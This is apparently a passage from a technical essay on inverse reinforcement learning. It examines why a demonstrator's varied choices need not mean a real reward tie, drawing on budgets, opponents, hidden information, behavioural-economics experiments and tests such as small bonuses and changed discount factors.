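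*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that human demonstrations differ detectably from data generated by the standard models. It also points to systematic departures that no choice of λ can reproduce, such as people's tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that random noise can't account for all the ways people fail to act optimally. Learning the model and the reward together from the same recordings doesn't solve the problem in general. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for the simplest joint explanation doesn't identify the right pair.

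## Finding other causes of varied behaviour

A three-to-one split between actions implies indifference under exact optimality and a noisy preference under soft-optimal models. Both interpretations assume that the recordings come from one demonstrator who knows the current state, faces no limits beyond those of the environment, and cares only about the expected sum of its rewards (plus entropy, in one of the soft-optimal models). When one of these assumptions fails, actions can vary without indifference or noise. An observer who assumes exact optimality still infers a tie, because that inference depends only on which actions appear in the data.

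| Cause | Why the actions vary | Is the inferred tie true? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | Different people make different choices | Only if they share a reward and are all optimal |
| Unrecorded information | The demonstrator responds to something the observer can't see | No, unless the difference happens to be zero |
| States that look alike | Mixing is the best the demonstrator can do without knowing the state | Only on average over those states |
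| A budget | Mixing uses up exactly the permitted amount | For reward minus priced cost, but not for reward |
| An opponent | A predictable player loses | Yes, while the opponent's play stays the same |
| An objective that favours mixing | The mixture is better than either action alone | No |
| Indecision | The demonstrator can't compare the options | No, because it has no settled comparison |
| Experimentation | The demonstrator tries options it may not prefer | No |

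### Pooled demonstrators

Suppose that 60% of the recorded runs in the two-state example come from someone who always stays, and 40% from someone who always goes from X and then stays at Y. Neither person's behaviour varies, but the pooled occupancies are 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0, the same as the three-to-one demonstrator's, so the observer infers the usual tie between staying and going at X.

If the two people share a reward and both are exactly optimal, the tie is real. If their rewards differ, the tie may hold for neither of them. Suppose both get 1 for staying at X, 2 for staying at Y and 0 for going back, but going gives the first person −1 and the second person 1. The first would lose 1 by going, and the second would lose 0.5 by staying at X for a step. With the other rewards fixed, the observer infers a reward of 0 for going, which is wrong for both. It also differs from the average reward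 for going, which is −0.2 when weighted by runs. Someone with that average reward would strictly prefer to stay.

The frequencies are misleading too. Fitting a soft-optimal model to the three-to-one split at X would give a preference of 1.10λ for staying, which neither person has.

Behaviour that looks like one stochastic policy could come from a pool of deterministic policies. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum prove in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* that m + 1 deterministic policies are enough to reproduce any stochastic policy's occupancy measure, where m is the dimension of the minimal face. They also show that these policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state.

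The occupancy measure determines how much each policy contributes if all the variation is in one state, but it may not if more states vary. In the two-state example, an occupancy of 0.25 for every pair could come from two equal groups, one that always stays and one that always switches. It could also come from three equal groups, none of which always stays. One stays at X and goes back from Y, one goes from X and stays at Y, and one always switches.

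Denardo and colleagues note that equal occupancies don't guarantee equal distributions over whole runs. In the 60/40 pool, no run stays at X for a while and then leaves, so an observer who keeps the runs separate has evidence that is missing from the occupancy measure.

### Information that one side lacks

The traveller's choice of road could depend on the weather. Suppose three mornings in four are dry. The left road is worth 1 more than the right in dry weather and 1 less in wet weather, and she always takes the better one. An observer who doesn't record the weather infers that the roads are equal, but they never are, and the left road is better by 0.5 on average. Adding the weather to the state would remove the tie by splitting the fork into two states, and she takes only one road in each.

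Many economists explain varied choices this way. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) traces the idea to Manski's 1977 work.

The opposite problem arises when the observer sees the state and the demonstrator doesn't. Suppose X and Y look the same to a demonstrator with no memory. At each step it can head for either X or Y, where heading for X means staying if it is at X and moving to X if it is at Y. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it changes state and 0 whenever it stays. If it heads for X with probability p, its occupancy of X is 1/4 + p/2 and its return is 1/4 + p − p², which is highest when p is 1/2.

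| Demonstrator | Best return |
|---|---|
| No memory, always heads for the same state | 0.25 |
| No memory, picks a direction at random | 0.5 |
| Can't see the state but remembers its last move | 0.75 |
| Sees the state | 1 |

The demonstrator that picks actions at random has an occupancy of 0.25 for every state-action pair. Because every pair has positive occupancy, an observer who assumes exact optimality concludes that the demonstrator is indifferent between all policies. But under its actual reward, the policies' returns differ as much as possible, from 0 for always staying to 1 for always switching.

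The two directions have equal value on average, which is weaker than having equal value in each state. If the demonstrator continues at random afterwards, then at X, heading for Y is worth 1.5 and heading for X is worth 0.5. At Y the values are reversed. The demonstrator is equally likely to be in either state, so each direction is worth 1 on average. This holds only while the demonstrator keeps mixing the two directions. If it always headed for X, its return would fall by half.

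Müller and Montúfar note that the best memoryless policy may have to be stochastic when the demonstrator only partly observes the state. After a given observation, the policy never needs to mix more actions than there are states that could have produced it. In the example, two states look alike and the demonstrator mixes two actions.

The geometry explains why the forced-tie argument fails. When X and Y look alike, the demonstrator must use the same action probabilities in both, so its occupancies have to satisfy

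d(X,a) × d(Y) = d(Y,a) × d(X) for each action a,

where a is a direction and d(X) and d(Y) are the total occupancies of the two states. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space*, add equations of this kind to the linear program. They multiply occupancies together, so the available behaviours no longer form a polytope. In the example they form a curve through the inside of the quadrilateral. The proof of the forced tie moved in a straight line through the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and this demonstrator can't follow that line.

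### Budgets

A demonstrator may also have to keep some cost within a limit. Suppose it makes a single decision between two actions, one with a reward and cost of 1 and the other with a reward and cost of 0, and its average cost can be at most 0.75. The best policy takes the first action 75% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the limit wrongly infers that the two rewards are equal.

The two actions do tie when the cost is weighted and subtracted from the reward. The weight is the extra return that one more unit of budget would bring, which is 1 here, so the first action is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the second. If the budget rose to 0.9, the demonstrator would take the first action 90% of the time, and with no limit on cost it would always take it.

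In a longer process, the budget b adds the constraint c·d ≤ b to the linear program, where c(s,a) is the amount of the budget that action a uses in state s. The dual program gains one unknown, the multiplier k ≥ 0, and r(s,a) − k·c(s,a) replaces r(s,a) in its constraints. Complementary slackness then gives the usual ties, but between action values computed from this adjusted reward. If the demonstrator doesn't use the whole budget, k is zero and the ties hold for the original reward.

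A cost constraint can produce the behaviour in the two-state example. Suppose the true rewards are 2 for staying at X, 0 for going, 2 for staying at Y and 0 for going back. Each step of staying at X costs 1, and the budget is 0.3. Always staying would give the highest return, but its cost of 0.5 exceeds the budget. The best permitted policy is the three-to-one split, with a cost of exactly 0.3 and a return of 1.8. The Lagrange multiplier on the cost is again 1, so subtracting the cost from the true rewards gives 1, 0, 2 and 0, the same feasible reward as in earlier sections. An observer who infers this reward believes that "stay" and "go" tie at X, although going is worth 2 less than staying under the true reward.

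A reward that replaces the budget with a penalty is also a poor substitute for the demonstrator's aim. It gives "always stay" and "go from X, stay at Y" the same return as the demonstrator's policy, even though "always stay" exceeds the budget and "go from X, stay at Y" has a true return of only 1.5. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can rank all policies as a constrained agent does, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the limit.

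A budget can explain only a little variation. With K budgets, the linear program has |S| + K constraints, so some optimal solution has at most |S| + K positive occupancies. If the demonstrator visits every state, it needs at least one action in each, which leaves at most K extra actions, so it never needs to mix in more than K states. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves this limit on extra actions for discounted returns, and *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a matching result for long-run averages. If a demonstrator with one budget varies its actions in ten states, the budget can account for at most one of them unless the budget-adjusted reward has other ties.

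The demonstrator can also choose how to mix. According to Denardo and colleagues, it can pick one of K + 1 deterministic policies at random before each run and keep to it. They also describe optimal policies that vary only in the early steps and then follow a deterministic rule. Recordings that start after those steps would contain no variation.

### Opponents

Suppose a patrol wants to stop the traveller and can watch only one road a day. Her reward is 1 if she gets through and 0 if the patrol catches her. The patrol's reward for catching her is 1 on the left road and 3 on the right.

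In a mixed equilibrium, players choose at random and no player can gain by changing only their own probabilities. Here the patrol watches each road half the time, and the traveller goes left three times in four. Either road gets her through half the time, so the tie between them is real. The patrol's expected payoff is also the same on either road, because 3/4 × 1 equals 1/4 × 3.

Her three-to-one split in favour of the left road reflects how much more the patrol values a catch on the right. If the patrol valued a catch equally on both roads, she would split her trips evenly, with no change in her own preferences. An observer with a soft-optimal model would mistake the split for a preference for the left road.

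The tie also depends on the patrol's current habits. If she always went left, the patrol would learn to watch that road and would catch her every time.

Players in a mixed equilibrium are indifferent between the actions they mix, so they have no reason to choose them with exactly the right probabilities. Harsanyi addressed this puzzle in 1973 by supposing that each player's payoffs differ slightly in ways the others can't see. Each player then almost always strictly prefers one action, but their choices look random to everyone else.

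Suppose the traveller has a slight extra liking for the left road, which varies each morning and is equally likely to take any value between −0.01 and 0.01. The patrol doesn't know the day's value. In equilibrium, the patrol watches the left road on 49.75% of days, which makes that road better for her by 0.005 before her liking is added. She goes left unless her liking is below −0.005, so she goes left on exactly three mornings in four without ever choosing at random.

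The inferred tie is therefore wrong by 0.005 on average. In the weather example, the observer also lacked something that the traveller knew, but the missing differences were as large as 1. Private information adds little error to an inferred tie when the differences it causes are small.

Harsanyi's result covers almost all games in which each player chooses once, but some mixed equilibria of sequential games can't arise in this way. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) extends the approach to sequential games by adding an independent shock to each player's payoff at every possible end of the game.

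### Objectives that favour mixing

Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so a mixture of policies can't have a higher expected return than the best policy in it. Under other objectives, a mixture can be strictly better than every policy in it.

A demonstrator may also vary its behaviour because it is maximising the worst of several returns. Suppose a parent spends each free day with one of two children. A day out is worth 1 to the first child and 3 to the second, and the parent wants the smaller of their two averages to be as large as possible. Spending three days in four with the first child gives both an average of 0.75. Always choosing the same child would leave the other with nothing, so the parent cares how the days are divided. An observer who assumes a single reward will still infer that the two choices are tied, but they are tied only in a weighted sum that counts the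 first child's benefit three times as heavily as the second's. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward reproduces the ranking of policies under this objective, unless one of the returns is never higher than any of the others.

Limits on risk have a similar effect. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives an example with a safe action, whose reward has mean and variance 0, and a risky action, whose reward has mean and variance 1. The variance may not exceed 1/2. Always taking the risky action exceeds this limit, and always taking the safe one earns nothing. Taking the risky action with probability p gives a mean of p and a variance of 2p − p², so the best p is about 0.29. With a limit of 0.4375, the best p would be exactly 1/4, which is another three-to-one split. The observer infers that the actions are equal, although the risky action's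 average reward is 1 higher.

Mixing is worthwhile here because the demonstrator has a hard limit on variance. If it instead subtracted a penalty of k times the variance, its objective would be p − k(2p − p²). This curves upwards in p, so its maximum would be at p = 0 or p = 1, and the demonstrator wouldn't mix.

A demonstrator that is concerned about variance can also base its choices on past rewards. In another example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis, a first action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the demonstrator then chooses between a certain 0 and a certain 1. If its total reward must have zero variance, it takes the 1 after receiving 0 and the 0 after receiving 1, so the total is always 1. An observer who records only the current state sees an even split at the second choice and, inferring a tie, would conclude that rewards of 0 and 1 are equally good. If the state includes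 the earlier reward, the demonstrator's rule is deterministic.

### People who choose to randomise

Some people seem to vary their choices on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked 80 undergraduates to choose between pairs of lotteries whose payouts depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In the first part, ten questions each came up three times, with other questions in between and no warning of the repeats. In a later part, seven of the questions each came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance.

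The design removes several ordinary reasons for the students to vary their choices. They received no feedback until the end, so they couldn't learn from trying different options. Only one randomly chosen round from these two parts counted for payment, so they had no reason to build a portfolio of lotteries across rounds.

The table gives the share of students who changed their answer to at least one question of each type.

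| Type of question | Repeats far apart | Repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery pays at least as much on every roll | 6% | 0% |
| One lottery is clearly better | 3% | 6% |
| Neither is clearly better | 90% | 70% |
| Any question | 90% | 71% |

Indifference is a poor explanation for these results. A student is indifferent only when the two lotteries are worth exactly the same to them, which should be rare, and the variation should occur where the lotteries are closest in value. In one question, the average payoffs differed by only half a token (20 tokens were worth a dollar), but one lottery never paid less than the other, and 6% of students varied their choice. In another, the averages differed by 7.25 tokens and neither lottery was clearly better, and 39% varied when the repeats were far apart. Differences in expected utility, estimated from each student's attitude to risk, didn't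 explain the pattern either.

In the first part, Agranov and Ortoleva also let students pay one token to have a coin flip choose between the two lotteries. Twenty-nine percent of the students did so at least once. Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries, and values a mixture at the average of its parts, would never pay for the coin. Most students who changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often to hedge.

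In one model that fits this behaviour, a person has several utility functions and judges each lottery by whichever function gives it the lowest value. A mixture of two lotteries can then be acceptable under every function even when neither lottery is. This resembles the example of the parent with two children, except that the competing claims are within one person.

According to Agranov and Ortoleva, 61% of the students varied their answers in both parts. Of the models they compared, only deliberate randomisation could explain this pattern. Another 23% varied their answers only when the repeats were far apart, as would be expected if their tastes changed or they made mistakes. The comparison assumes that tastes stay fixed while the same question is repeated in a row. If tastes can change even between consecutive questions, random tastes could also explain the 61%.

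Later studies disagree about the cause. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the persistent variation and found that neither difficulty nor mental load explained it. People randomised more when prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, favoured different options. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, a survey by Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), reports a desire to randomise in several other areas, including games and choices about other people's payoffs. But Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures*, which used an experiment to separate the explanations, found that ordinary stochastic choice accounted for most mixing. A true preference for mixtures, or an inability to compare the options, accounted for only a small share. An observer therefore can't assume that a person varies their choices on purpose, but the inferred tie would be false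 under either account.

### Indecision and experimentation

Ok and Tserenjigmid distinguish three reasons why the choices of someone with stable preferences might vary. An indifferent person chooses at random among equally good options. An indecisive person rules out clearly worse options and chooses at random among the rest, which they cannot compare. An experimenting person usually takes the best option but occasionally tries a worse one, and tries the worst options least often.

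Their test for indifference uses the same information as a forced tie, namely which options have positive probability. They warn that passing the test is necessary for indifference but not sufficient. Someone who gives every option some probability passes automatically. In their example, a person who chooses x over y 99% of the time also passes, but they find it more plausible that the person prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake or has a change of mood.

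Indecision differs from indifference in how the two options compare with other options. If two options are equal, anything better than one is also better than the other. An indecisive person may prefer x plus a small sum of money to x, yet be unable to compare x plus the money with y. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe someone who splits evenly between x and y, and between x and z, but always chooses y over z. Indifference can't explain this, because x would have to equal both y and z, and y would then equal z. An observer who assumes exact optimality won't notice the problem, because equal rewards for all three options are feasible and make always choosing y over z one of many optimal behaviours. Gerasimou (2021) finds that allowing for both indifference and an inability to compare options can make models of people's choices more accurate.

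Experimentation can create ties even with options that the demonstrator ranks last. Suppose someone prefers x to y and y to z, and in every menu takes the best option 90% of the time and the second best 10% of the time. This person never takes z when all three are available. But when only y and z are available, z is second best and is sometimes chosen, so the observer must conclude that z is as good as y. The menu of x and y forces another tie, so all three options end up equal, even though the choice frequencies would have given the correct order. A learning program recorded during training can also create ties. If it picks one of two actions at random half the time and otherwise takes the one it currently rates higher, it will produce a three-to-one split however large the difference between their ratings.

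Experimentation can also be fully rational. Suppose the left road is worth 1 a day, and the right road is worth either 3 a day, with probability 1/4, or nothing. For simplicity, the traveller returns to the fork every morning whichever road she takes, and her discount factor is 0.9. Always going left is worth 10. If she tries the right road once and then keeps to the better one, she can expect 1/4 × 30 + 3/4 × 9 = 14.25. So she tries the right road, finds that it is worth nothing, and goes left from then on. The observer records one trip to the right and many to the left. If he assumes that she is exactly optimal, he must infer that the two roads are tied, although their rewards are 0 and 1. She was never indifferent, because the right road was strictly better until she tried it and the left road was strictly better afterwards. The observer infers a tie because he left her knowledge of the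 right road out of her state.

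## Testing whether a tie is real

An observer who has kept a record of each run can rule out some of these causes without collecting more data. The traveller who tries the right road once and gives it up makes her only right turn near the start, while an indifferent or noisy traveller keeps turning right at the same rate throughout.

### Looking at whole runs

In the two-state example, the three-to-one demonstrator has the same occupancy measure as a pool in which 60% of runs come from someone who always stays and 40% from someone who always goes from X, but the runs look quite different. For each successive visit to X, the table gives the share of runs still there that go.

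| Visit to X | One demonstrator who mixes at every visit | 60/40 pool |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 40% |
| Second | 25% | 0% |
| Third | 25% | 0% |

Everyone in the pool who leaves does so at the first visit, so a single run that stays at the first visit to X and leaves at a later one rules out this pool, unless the run contains a slip. Ruling out independent mixing doesn't take many runs either. If 11 runs stay at the first visit, the chance under independent mixing that none leaves at the second is 0.75¹¹, or about 4%.

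If runs rarely return to the same state, the observer can compare choices across states instead. A demonstrator who tosses a coin before each run to decide whether to always stay or always switch has the same occupancies as one who chooses between staying and switching with equal probability at every visit. But after moving from X to Y, the coin-tosser always goes back at the next step, while the other goes back half the time.

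Repetition within a run doesn't prove that the recordings come from several people, because the coin-tosser, a single demonstrator, can produce it too. To tell whether they do, the observer needs to know who produced each run and whether the same person's choices vary between runs.

In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people the same 15 menus of lotteries five times each, without feedback, and let them defer a choice at a small expected cost. In the last round, 57.5% chose in line with a strict ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice the share in the first round. Much of the early variation therefore disappeared with practice, so an observer should check whether a tie persists in later rounds. About a quarter of the participants fitted a stable ranking over all 75 decisions when the ranking could include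 ties, and about half of that group revealed at least one tie. Some ties are therefore real, but Dohmen and Gerasimou quote a 1959 warning from Davidson and Marschak that treating every inconsistent choice as indifference would "probably make indifference all-pervasive".

The test assumes that the recorded state contains everything that carries over between choices. If wet weather lasts for days, a traveller who responds to the weather will make the same choice for days, and her runs will look like those from a pool of demonstrators. Repetition is therefore good evidence against independent mixing but weak evidence for any particular alternative. If the choices look independent, the demonstrator could still be indifferent, soft-optimal, prone to slips or limited by a budget. These explanations differ in how the choices should change when one action becomes slightly better.

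### Adding a small bonus

Suppose the observer adds a bonus of 0.1 to the three-to-one demonstrator's reward the first time it goes from X in a run. Before the bonus, with rewards of 1 for staying at X, 0 for going and 2 for staying at Y, both actions at X are worth 2. With the bonus, going at once is worth 2.1, staying for one step before going is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2.1 = 2.05, and staying forever is still worth 2. An exactly optimal demonstrator will therefore always go at once.

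Under Boltzmann rationality, the bonus multiplies the odds of going by exp(0.1/λ). The odds start at 1 to 3, so

- at λ = 1, they become 1.105/3 = 0.368, and the chance of going is 0.368/1.368 = 26.9%;
- at λ = 0.1, they become 2.718/3 = 0.906, and the chance of going is 0.906/1.906 = 47.5%.

The response is larger at the lower temperature because the original preference for staying, 1.10λ, is then only 0.11, and the bonus nearly cancels it. (Under maximum causal entropy the figures are 26.5% and 41.4%, because a demonstrator who stays may still collect the bonus later.)

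| Demonstrator | Chance of going, no bonus | Chance of going, bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal and indifferent | 25% | 100% |
| Soft-optimal, λ = 1 | 25% | 26.9% |
| Soft-optimal, λ = 0.1 | 25% | 47.5% |
| Prefers staying by 1, slips on a quarter of visits | 25% | 25% |
| Limited by a budget for staying at X | 25% | 25% |

The budget in the last row is the earlier one, where each step of staying at X costs 1 and the average cost over all runs can be at most 0.3. Staying on three visits in four uses it up exactly, because runs that start at X cost 0.6 on average and the half that start at Y cost nothing. That demonstrator would stay more if the budget allowed it, even with a bonus of 0.1 for going. But the observer has to offer the bonus in every run. If only a few runs carried the bonus and the budget covered all runs together, the demonstrator could go in those few and use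 the budget it saved to stay longer in the rest, which would make it look indifferent.

A complete switch shows that going was worse than staying by less than 0.1, which is a slightly weaker conclusion than a tie. A soft-optimal demonstrator with λ = 0.01 would also go more than 99.9% of the time with the bonus, because it preferred staying by only 0.011 without it. The observer can repeat the test with the bonus on staying. If the demonstrator switches completely both times, the two values are within 0.1 of each other. Smaller bonuses can narrow this range, but no finite bonus can show that the difference is exactly zero.

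The smaller the demonstrator's response to the bonus, the more data the observer needs. With the bonus, the demonstrator with λ = 1 has only about a 0.14% chance of choosing "go" five times in a row. But telling its 26.9% rate of "go" with the bonus from its 25% rate without it takes about 8,000 visits under each condition, for 80% power at the usual 5% level. At λ = 0.1, about 70 of each are enough. A bonus of 1 would raise the λ = 1 demonstrator's rate to 47.5%, so the test would need far fewer visits. However, it would also sway a demonstrator who strictly preferred staying by 0.9, so a preference that large could be mistaken for a tie.

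It can help to increase the bonus until the demonstrator's choices change. The demonstrator who slips goes on a quarter of visits until the bonus exceeds 1, and then on three quarters, because its slips now lead it to stay. The demonstrator with the budget switches completely at a bonus of 2. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, dividing the bonus by the change in log odds gives λ. Choice frequencies alone can't provide this scale, which lets us express a preference of 1.10λ in units of the bonus.

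This arithmetic assumes that the observer knows how much the bonus is worth to the demonstrator. The observer can't treat a payment of ten cents as a reward of 0.1 without some basis for the conversion. People may overlook a small payment or suspect that something is wrong with an action that carries a bonus. A program that follows a stored policy won't respond until it plans again. In each case, the demonstrator would seem to have a strict preference. A useful control is to offer the same bonus on one of two identical options. If the demonstrator doesn't take it there, its failure to respond at X isn't evidence either way about the tie.

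The test is also harder to read when an opponent adapts. If the traveller is offered 0.1 for taking the right road, whether or not the patrol catches her, she will at first always go right. The patrol will notice, and in the new equilibrium it watches the left road on 45% of days instead of 50%. Her split then returns to three to one, because it depends on the patrol's payoffs and not on hers. An observer would therefore detect a real tie from her first few choices after the offer, but not from her long-run frequencies.

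### Small improvements and indecision

Economists and philosophers use nearly the same test to distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. They improve one option slightly, which should settle the choice for someone who was indifferent.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, used this idea in an experiment. Participants chose between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour came out. Urn B's mixture was unknown and stayed the same. Participants knew Urn A's mixture, and its number of winning balls fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five over 21 decisions. Each step changed Urn A's expected payout by 75 cents. Participants could also pick a middle option, "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random draw. Someone who can rank the urns should be indifferent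 at one step at most, because five more winning balls make Urn A strictly better.

Cettolin and Riedl left 20 of the 55 participants out of the main analysis because they made choices in the first or last decision that could only hurt them, such as turning down a certain €15. Among the other 35, 23% never used the middle option, 29% used it once and 48% used it at least twice. Most of the repeat users picked it at neighbouring steps, as expected if they had a range of plausible guesses about Urn B's chance of winning. For example, someone who puts that chance between 33% and 47% has no clear choice when Urn A's chance is 35%, 40% or 45%.

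A control experiment replaced Urn B with a guaranteed €7.50, and 90% of participants then used the middle option at most once. This makes it unlikely that people overlooked a difference of 75 cents. When another version raised Urn B's prize to €20, about 60% of participants used the middle option repeatedly, and they tended to use it at higher winning chances for Urn A, as the explanation predicts.

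People might also choose the random draw because they like to hedge. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), the published version of the study, adds an experiment to separate the two motives. Among participants whose choices had ruled out the standard models, about half behaved as if they couldn't compare the urns, about a third behaved as if they preferred to randomise, and the rest fitted both explanations.

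Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, use a stricter test. Their 218 participants bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars, and could divide the probability between the two bets. For each bet, participants also stated the chance of winning that would make an ordinary lottery equally good. They could answer with a range, and a coin flip decided between the bet and any lottery inside that range.

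Some answers are impossible for a person who can rank all options, even if she likes to hedge. Suppose she gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets. At the top of the range, she has accepted a coin flip between the left bet and a 55% lottery when she could have had the lottery for certain, and likewise for the right bet. If she ranks all options and likes hedging, an equal mixture of these two gambles should be at least as good to her as the 55% lottery. But exactly one of the bets wins, so the mixture has a 52.5% chance of winning whichever shape is larger, and she prefers a 55% chance.

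Participants divided the probability between the bets in 63% of rounds. Their answers fitted indifference in 32% of these rounds, a taste for hedging in 38%, and no complete ranking of this general kind in the remaining 30%. The same person often behaved differently in different rounds. People were about equally accurate with a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles of the same areas (58% and 55% correct). But they reported an exact fifty-fifty judgement half the time for the squares and only 18% of the time for the rectangles, where they had to weigh two side lengths. An observer who sees only an even split can't tell whether it reflects an exact fifty-fifty judgement or a less precise one.

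For inverse reinforcement learning, these results mean that a person who doesn't respond to a bonus may not have settled how the options compare. Sautua describes an experiment in which participants held a randomly assigned gamble and were offered a small bonus to switch to another that was equally risky or equally ambiguous. According to *La incertidumbre causa inercia en la toma de decisiones*, indecision and the fear of regret were equally important reasons for keeping the original gamble. A refusal to switch is therefore evidence against indifference, but it doesn't show why the person refused. In an earlier study, *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone a choice at a small cost and concluded that their preferences were significantly incomplete. Halevy and colleagues point out that people may also pay to postpone because they expect to learn something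 or want to keep their options open.

The small-improvement test also assumes that preferences are transitive, so that anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) objects that the same responses could show a failure of transitivity rather than the absence of a tie, and that choosing between these conclusions requires an independent reason. An observer who infers a numerical reward has already assumed transitivity, since numerical rewards always rank options transitively.

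### Changing the environment

Changing the transitions or the discount factor takes longer than adding a bonus, because the demonstrator has to learn the new environment before its behaviour is informative. But the observer may learn much more of the reward this way. If the demonstrator discounts because each run may end after any step, the observer can change the discount factor simply by making runs end less often.

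What a second environment reveals depends on the model of behaviour. Take a demonstrator who follows maximum causal entropy with a known λ. In one environment, the reward is λ ln π(a|s) plus shaping terms that contain an unknown value for each state. If the reward stays the same in a second environment, the two expressions for it must agree:

λ ln π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = λ ln π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′).

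There is one such equation for each state-action pair and only two unknowns for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant, but their definition of "enough" is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent condition, that the matrix of coefficients in these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. If only the discount factor changes, a simpler matrix can be used. It stacks the differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others, and must have rank |S| − 1. With two states, it's enough that the actions lead to different places, so the example qualifies.

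The three rewards in the next table all explain the three-to-one split at λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, but they predict different behaviour when the discount factor rises to 0.6. For simplicity, "back" is unavailable, since the demonstrator never takes it.

| Rewards for stay at X, go, stay at Y | Chance of going at 0.5 | Chance of going at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71, −1.39, 2 | 25% | 32% |
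| 1.71, 1.61, 1 | 25% | 19% |
| 2.71, 3.61, 1 | 25% | 13% |

An observer who sees the demonstrator go 32% of the time at 0.6 can therefore recover the first reward, up to a constant. But the inferred reward is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the observer fixes the reward for staying at Y at 2 and measures 33% instead of 32%, the inferred reward for going falls from −1.39 to about −1.66. Cao and colleagues note that this sensitivity depends on how close the equations are to being redundant, and they are almost redundant when the two discount factors are close together.

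Rolland and colleagues prove that some parts of a reward stay hidden, however many environments are used, when the state includes something the demonstrator can't influence, such as the weather. A traveller may enjoy dry days, but she can't bring them about, so this preference never affects her choices. This doesn't affect a test for ties, because the weather adds the same amount to the reward for every action available that day. They also give conditions under which two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third, even though the full reward remains unknown.

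Under exact optimality, the same change produces a jump. In the two-state example, the tie at 0.5 requires r(X,go) = 2r(X,stay) − r(Y,stay). At 0.6, the value of going exceeds the value of staying forever by

r(X,go) + 1.5r(Y,stay) − 2.5r(X,stay) = 0.5 × (r(Y,stay) − r(X,stay)).

The demonstrator will always go if staying is more rewarding at Y than at X, and always stay if it is less rewarding. It can keep mixing only if the two rewards are equal. If the tie is real, a single switch to always going shows that the demonstrator's rewards for staying at X, going, and staying at Y are 0, −1 and 1, up to a constant and a positive multiple. Cao and colleagues cite Amin and Singh, who use several suitably chosen environments to reach the same kind of limit for rewards that depend only on the state.

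If the demonstrator instead keeps the same three-to-one split at 0.6, a steady rate of slips explains it at least as well as equal rewards. A bonus can distinguish between the two, because an indifferent demonstrator will take it. Comparing environments also requires the reward to be the same in both. Someone who enjoys the walk to the inn may feel differently about it once the road is unreliable, and the equations would then combine two different rewards into one that describes neither.

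### The limit of behavioural evidence

A sceptic can accept the results of all these tests and still dispute what they imply about the reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models an agent as a reward and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward and produces that policy.

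Suppose a demonstrator always stays in both states. Three simple pairs explain this behaviour:

- a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for leaving, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- a reward of −1 for staying and 0 for leaving, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward;
- a reward of 0 for everything, with a planner that always stays.

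A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits the behaviour produces the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest such pair. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs above, which makes these pairs about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite also takes only a few lines, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's true reward from its negative.

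They also argue that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones, since it has to specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. This is a conjecture with informal support, but neither the sign problem nor the basic result that any reward fits depends on it. The proofs need a "reasonable" programming language, because a contrived one could give the true explanation the shortest description.

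If the planner is unknown, more environments don't necessarily help, because a wrong reward can still fit the demonstrator's behaviour in each new environment when paired with a suitable planner. This is consistent with the theorems of Cao et al. and Rolland et al., which assume an entropy-maximising planner with a known temperature and solve only for the reward.

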